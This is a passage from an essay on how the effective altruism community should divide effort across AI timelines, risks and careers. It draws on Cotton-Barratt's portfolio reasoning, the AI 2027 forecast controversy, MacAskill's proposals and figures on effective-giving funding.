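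In 2015 he had also described the opposite danger. People hate looking silly, so they may avoid preparing for an unlikely early arrival because the preparation will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. He suspected that this outweighed people's liking for close, concrete problems and left too few people preparing for early AI. He also saw the danger of false alarms, but thought people could guard against it.

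A dispute that began in 2025 tested the argument. In April of that year, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but did not think it more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

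By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. In January the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The forecasters replied that they had never been confident about 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the year they previously considered most likely with their new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to the end of 2030, and Lifland's to 2035, but both shifts were smaller than the headlines implied.

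The forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can fully replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all. They estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

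This episode supports Cotton-Barratt's worry and suggests that he understated it. The forecasters had never said "definitely", but a year in the title was enough to cause the backlash, which came more than a year before 2027 began. The forecasters now want AI companies to pause or slow down urgently, and some of the officials they need to persuade have already heard that the danger was postponed. Ord expected more backlash once 2027 had passed, because so many news outlets had reported the scenario as a firm prediction.

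The publicity also did some good. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the title had made people focus on dates more than the team expected, but that many had moved in the right direction by accepting that AI could arrive soon. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to a critic of the forecasts, argues that most people outside AI safety react too little to short timelines. Nobody has measured how many people took AI more seriously because of the scenario and how many stopped listening, so the net effect is unknown. But the forecasters could have avoided much of the confusion by putting a range of years in the title, though that would have made it less memorable.

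### Accidents, misuse and influence after AI exists

Cotton-Barratt suggests applying similar thinking to other uncertainties, such as how much of the danger comes from catastrophic accidents with powerful AI and how much from people misusing it. The community could give each possibility some weight, consider its leverage over each and decide whether to divide its effort.

The formula for timelines doesn't apply directly to accidents and misuse. Transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, so the horizons exclude one another, but accidents and misuse can both happen in the same world. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic accident and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophic misuse. The chance of avoiding both is 64 per cent. If safety work raises the chance of avoiding an accident to 85 per cent, the chance of avoiding both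 rises to 68 per cent, a gain of four points. If the chance of avoiding misuse were only 40 per cent, the same work would gain two points. Success on one problem is therefore worth more when the other is likely to go well. Forethought applied the same reasoning to takeover and the value of the future.

The do-no-damage rule matters here too. A method that makes AI follow its user's instructions more reliably reduces accidents, but it also makes the system more useful to someone with harmful aims. Testing a system for dangerous abilities before release can help with both accidents and misuse, which reduces the need to choose between them.

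Cotton-Barratt also asks how much influence over the future comes during AI's development and how much comes afterwards. He suggests trying to affect what people will want once AI exists if most of the influence depends on that. Multiplier's *Timelines to what* proposes measuring timelines to the moment when people will make the most important decisions, rather than to a given level of AI ability. These dates can be far apart. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, AI takes over openly in 2030, but Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes around the end of 2027. In that scenario, a plan to influence events in 2029 would come too late, even though daily life would still seem fine.

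There are too many uncertainties about AI to split effort over all of them. Cotton-Barratt showed a slide full of them and said people would have to pick and choose. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, more than the people then working on AI safety could have covered. A question is worth splitting effort over when the two answers call for different work and the community can influence the outcome under both.

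## Who should work on AI, and who should not

Once a community has a rough idea of how to divide its effort, its members still have to decide who does what. Cotton-Barratt explains this with a cartoon in which Harry, Hermione and Ron from the Harry Potter books must each take one of three tasks. Hermione is the best at all three but can only do one, so they need to find the assignment that gets every task done well.

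The table gives them invented scores for three jobs the community might need.

| | Safety research | Raising money | Building an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Harry | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Ron | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If Hermione does research, where she scores highest, the best total is 21, with Harry building the institution and Ron raising money. If Hermione and Harry swap jobs, the total rises to 23, the highest for any of the six possible assignments, because Hermione loses one point and Harry gains three. Ron should raise money in either case, although Hermione would raise more.

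Hermione can't tell which task she should do from her own scores alone. If Harry scored only 6 for research, for example, she should do the research herself. Cotton-Barratt thinks local groups and whole organisations can divide up their responsibilities in the same way.

This example relies heavily on the rule of one person per task. If research were three times as valuable as scored and had room for everyone, Ron would score 9 as a researcher and 5 as a fundraiser. All three people should then do research, and the caricature that everyone should quit their job for AI would be right. Cotton-Barratt's case against that caricature therefore depends on how much more AI matters than other work and how many people can usefully work on it.

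### Leaving work to people in the future

Cotton-Barratt applies the same idea to time, so he would leave the concrete problems of distant AI to later generations and start things now that compound. Unlike a safety technique written forty years early, a community can keep growing. At 5 per cent a year, it is seven times as large after forty years, but only 2.7 times as large by the same date if it starts twenty years later.

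But the benefits of building an institution compound only if it survives. The Future of Humanity Institute no longer exists, though Cotton-Barratt and some of his former colleagues there still write about the same questions.

### Advice to individuals

Cotton-Barratt suggests that people ask themselves, and others, whether they could realistically be professional safety researchers. Other people's opinions are often more reliable because self-confidence varies so much. He thinks most members of the community will never have the specialised skills for technical research, and tells them not to quit their jobs to attempt it. They could instead fund it, or build institutions that would help if AI takes a long time to develop. They could also do work that would be useful if one of his four assumptions is false, such as fighting malaria, which does good even if AI never has much impact.

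This is sensible advice about technical research, but it rules out fewer people from AI work than it seems to. Someone who could never be a technical researcher might be an excellent lawyer or civil servant working on AI, and Cotton-Barratt himself counts governance among the important fields.

The choice is especially hard at the start of a career. In a discussion of Häberli's *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), a first-year student estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI able to do AI research by itself would arrive by 2040. Rushing towards a job at a top AI laboratory might be the right choice if such AI arrived within five years, but would otherwise leave the student with shallow skills. The student preferred to continue as planned and switch only after a clear signal, such as cautious superforecasters predicting AGI before 2040. Superforecasters had not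 predicted this by spring 2026, but they have been among the slowest to foresee recent progress, so it may be too late to retrain by the time they do.

### Real reasons and borrowed beliefs

People who share a portfolio have to pool their beliefs, so they need to know where those beliefs come from. Cotton-Barratt asks them to give their real reasons, even if that means citing a blog post by Carl Shulman, a researcher they consider very smart. If they were convinced by their trust in Shulman, Cotton-Barratt wants them to admit it, even if they can repeat some of his arguments, so that others know where to check.

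Suppose ten members estimate the chance of imminent AI. Eight say 60 per cent because they read the same blogger, and two who worked it out for themselves say 20 per cent. The average of the ten answers is 52 per cent, but counting the blogger only once gives 33 per cent. Imminent AI would get 41 per cent of the community's effort under the higher figure, instead of 25 per cent under the lower. This assumes the leverages from the earlier portfolio example, with the remaining probability split among the other horizons in the same ratio as in that example's first forecast. The blogger might deserve extra weight as an expert, but the community should decide that knowingly.

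In *Deferring* (2022), Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between deferring to people because they are more likely to be right and deferring to them because they have the authority to decide. He thinks both are useful, since nobody can master every subject and large projects need someone to settle the plan. But people who defer get less practice at forming their own views. They may also read a single article and then act on what they imagine an expert would advise. When beliefs pass through a long chain of people, those at the end may keep repeating a forecast after its author has dropped it.

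The essay also helps with a problem Cotton-Barratt left open in 2017. A portfolio approach may require some people to prepare for AI arrival times they consider unlikely. He wants people to be more willing to take jobs on plans they don't fully believe in, and to be open about their doubts. He warns that groups that won't ask for this cooperation will put social pressure on members to believe in the plans, which coordinates people less well and damages their thinking more. He is less confident that even beginners should defer to others about which causes matter most.

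It is hard to tell how much hidden deference there is. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people, how engaged they felt with effective altruism best predicted which causes they favoured, and the more engaged gave AI a higher priority (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). They may have heard better arguments or absorbed their friends' views, or people who disagreed may have left. One commenter on Häberli's post suspected that questioning short timelines had become low-status in the movement and could put people's funding at risk.

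### The case for moving people to AI

Shorter timelines have reopened the question of how many people should switch to working on AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The nonprofit had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier, and wanted to influence it before laws and norms were in place. They would keep their existing advice on other causes online but publish little new advice on them.

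Even so, they didn't think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. They called the change a bet that might not work, and admitted it would leave other causes more neglected. They pointed to other career advisers, such as Animal Advocacy Careers, and hoped new organisations would fill the remaining gaps. An organisation can reasonably specialise in this way, but the wider community gains only if someone takes over the work it drops.

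Some effective altruists go further and argue that AI makes nearly all other work useless. If AI goes well, it will cure malaria and end factory farming. If it goes badly, everyone may be dead, and earlier progress won't matter. And if nobody can predict what it will change, people should save their resources until the dust settles. Behind all this is an argument with three premises:

- Almost all the value of the future depends on how the arrival of AI goes.
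- If so, the only effective thing to do is to make it go well.
- Only direct work on AI can do that.

The first premise leaves out work that does its good before AI arrives. Insecticide-treated bed nets last about three years, so AI that arrives in 2032 makes no difference to a net hung today. The premise may also exaggerate what AI can solve. AI might make cultured meat cheap, but people would still have to want it, and meat companies would use AI to defend their business. Past predictions of total transformation have also failed. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or a single world government. One failed prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but still a reason not to treat the premise as certain.

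The third premise looks wrong even if AI is decisive. For example, better disease surveillance would help against a pandemic that someone had designed with AI. Uncertainty about the future also affects AI safety work, because today's research may not suit future AI systems.

People can have good reason to switch to AI even though other work is still useful. A malaria project can keep all its value and still do less good than a project on AI. In the Harry Potter example, Ron's score for raising money never fell, but he should still have switched once research was worth three times as much. This is the strongest argument for working on AI. To answer it, people have to compare particular projects and how well they would fit each one.

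### Adapting other causes and widening the work on AI

Häberli thinks the community is wrong to treat the question as a choice between AI safety and everything else. He wants every cause to plan for AI that transforms the world within 10 to 15 years, and to ask whether its current projects would still make sense. His example is education. In a Nigerian trial, students who used a chatbot to study English twice a week for six weeks reportedly made as much progress as they normally would in two years. In Ghana, pupils with an AI mathematics tutor improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 points for the others, though a quarter of participants dropped out because of poor attendance. If results like these hold up, a charity with a twenty-year plan to train teachers should at least compare that plan with tutoring software.

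The danger is that people will make small adjustments to what they already do and never ask whether they could do far more good elsewhere. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed a larger change, in which the movement would take on the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well while continuing its work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics. About 15 per cent of its members, rising to 30 per cent or more over time, would work mainly on newer areas such as the welfare of AI systems, the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the governance of space.

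MacAskill's proposal amounts to applying comparative advantage to a whole movement. AI safety can attract people without the movement's help because it already has fellowships and, at some employers, starting pay of around a million dollars a year including shares. The newer areas have almost nobody in training. The same reasoning implies that Hermione should do something else once Harry is a good enough researcher.

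MacAskill also thinks the newer areas suit students. A 20-year-old who took three years to become useful in AI safety would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. On MacAskill's median timeline, that leaves only a few years before safety work comes too late, whereas questions about power and rights would still matter afterwards. But the newer areas have few jobs so far, and he expects most people to follow other careers until there are more.

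Nick Laing, a commenter, replied that a movement also needs thousands of people to continue the work they have started, and that moving them too soon could waste the influence they have built. MacAskill answered that the best causes can do far more good than merely good ones, and that AI will change the world too much for the old priorities to remain right.

Both points are reasonable, and they apply to different people. Someone with twenty years in malaria control would lose the use of most of their skills and contacts by moving to AI, while a student would lose little. Cotton-Barratt's claim that most people shouldn't switch to safety research still looks right for those with established careers in other fields. It is much weaker as advice to students, who could prepare for many kinds of work on AI besides technical research.

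### How the movement divides its money

Moore (2026) reports in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations directing donations on effective altruist principles moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The table compares his rough estimates of where the money went with the average division of resources that respondents to the 2024 survey wanted.

| Area | Share of money, 2025 | Share that survey respondents wanted |
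|---|---|---|
| Global health (survey: all near-term human causes) | about 50% | 36.6% |
| Global catastrophic risks (survey: all longtermist causes) | about 30% | 35.0% |
| Animal welfare | about 10% | 24.3% |
| Climate and other | about 10% | 10.0% |

The catastrophic risks category includes pandemics as well as AI, so AI's share is below 30 per cent, but it has probably grown fast. Spending on the whole category rose from about $240 million in 2024 to about $600 million in 2025.

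Compared with what survey respondents wanted, the community's largest shortfall is in animal welfare, not AI. The comparison is only approximate because the categories don't match exactly, the survey averages add up to 106 per cent, and the survey covered all resources, including people's time. Many respondents may also have moved towards AI since 2024.

Members' opinions have limited influence on total funding because two organisations account for nearly 80 per cent of it. Coefficient Giving put about half of its roughly $1 billion into catastrophic risks, and GiveWell put all of its $490 million into global health.

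New donors who got rich from AI could expand funding more than ever before, although Moore isn't sure when the money will arrive or how they will spend it. MacAskill expects billions of dollars, and thinks it will be harder to know how to use the money than to get it. If so, donating is a weaker alternative to research than it was in 2017, at least for people on ordinary salaries, and finding or running good projects is a stronger one.

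### Cotton-Barratt's later position

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob called rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. This was a stronger claim than in 2017, when he called AI "very plausibly a big part" of an uncertain world. They suggested that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on AI tools that reduce it, and that more than half might do so later. Such tools could forecast new dangers, help countries negotiate or automate safety research. Developing one a few months sooner could matter a lot if it then arrived before the danger it guards against.

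The 30 per cent is a guess, and it applies only to people already in the field, so it doesn't imply that malaria researchers should switch. Cotton-Barratt still wants to help people reason and coordinate better, as he did in 2017, but he now expects software to do much of what he had hoped institutions would do. He has also shortened the timescale for leaving work to the future, and he and Vaintrob advise people to consider postponing tasks that AI will soon do cheaply.

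Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *The crucible*, kept the portfolio approach but applied it to different dangers instead of different dates. He thinks individuals and organisations can specialise but the community should stay broad, because measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, tightly containing AI systems could prevent people from using them to solve other problems, and spreading power widely to prevent coups could make it harder to control misaligned AI.

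He has also become warier of acting on whatever looks best in a calculation. He thinks people have done better when they analysed the strategic picture carefully and then held back a little from maximising. He gives no examples, but this caution is consistent with the uncertainty in his 2015 estimates of leverage.

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut focused on what AI will transform first rather than when it will transform the world. AI might speed up the economy, or change how people find information and make decisions, well before anyone builds AGI. They argue that people today have a comparative advantage in shaping the earliest changes because only they can do it, while more people will work on the later ones, probably with a lot of help from AI. In 2017, the same reasoning led Cotton-Barratt to recommend slow-growing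 institutions for AI that was decades away.

The advice works less well if AI changes little until a sudden breakthrough makes it vastly more capable. The three think this is less likely because technology rarely advances in such large jumps. They suspect that this scenario gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. But AI has so far changed the economy only modestly, and if the AI Futures forecasters are right about 2027, there may be little time for better tools to change how people make decisions.
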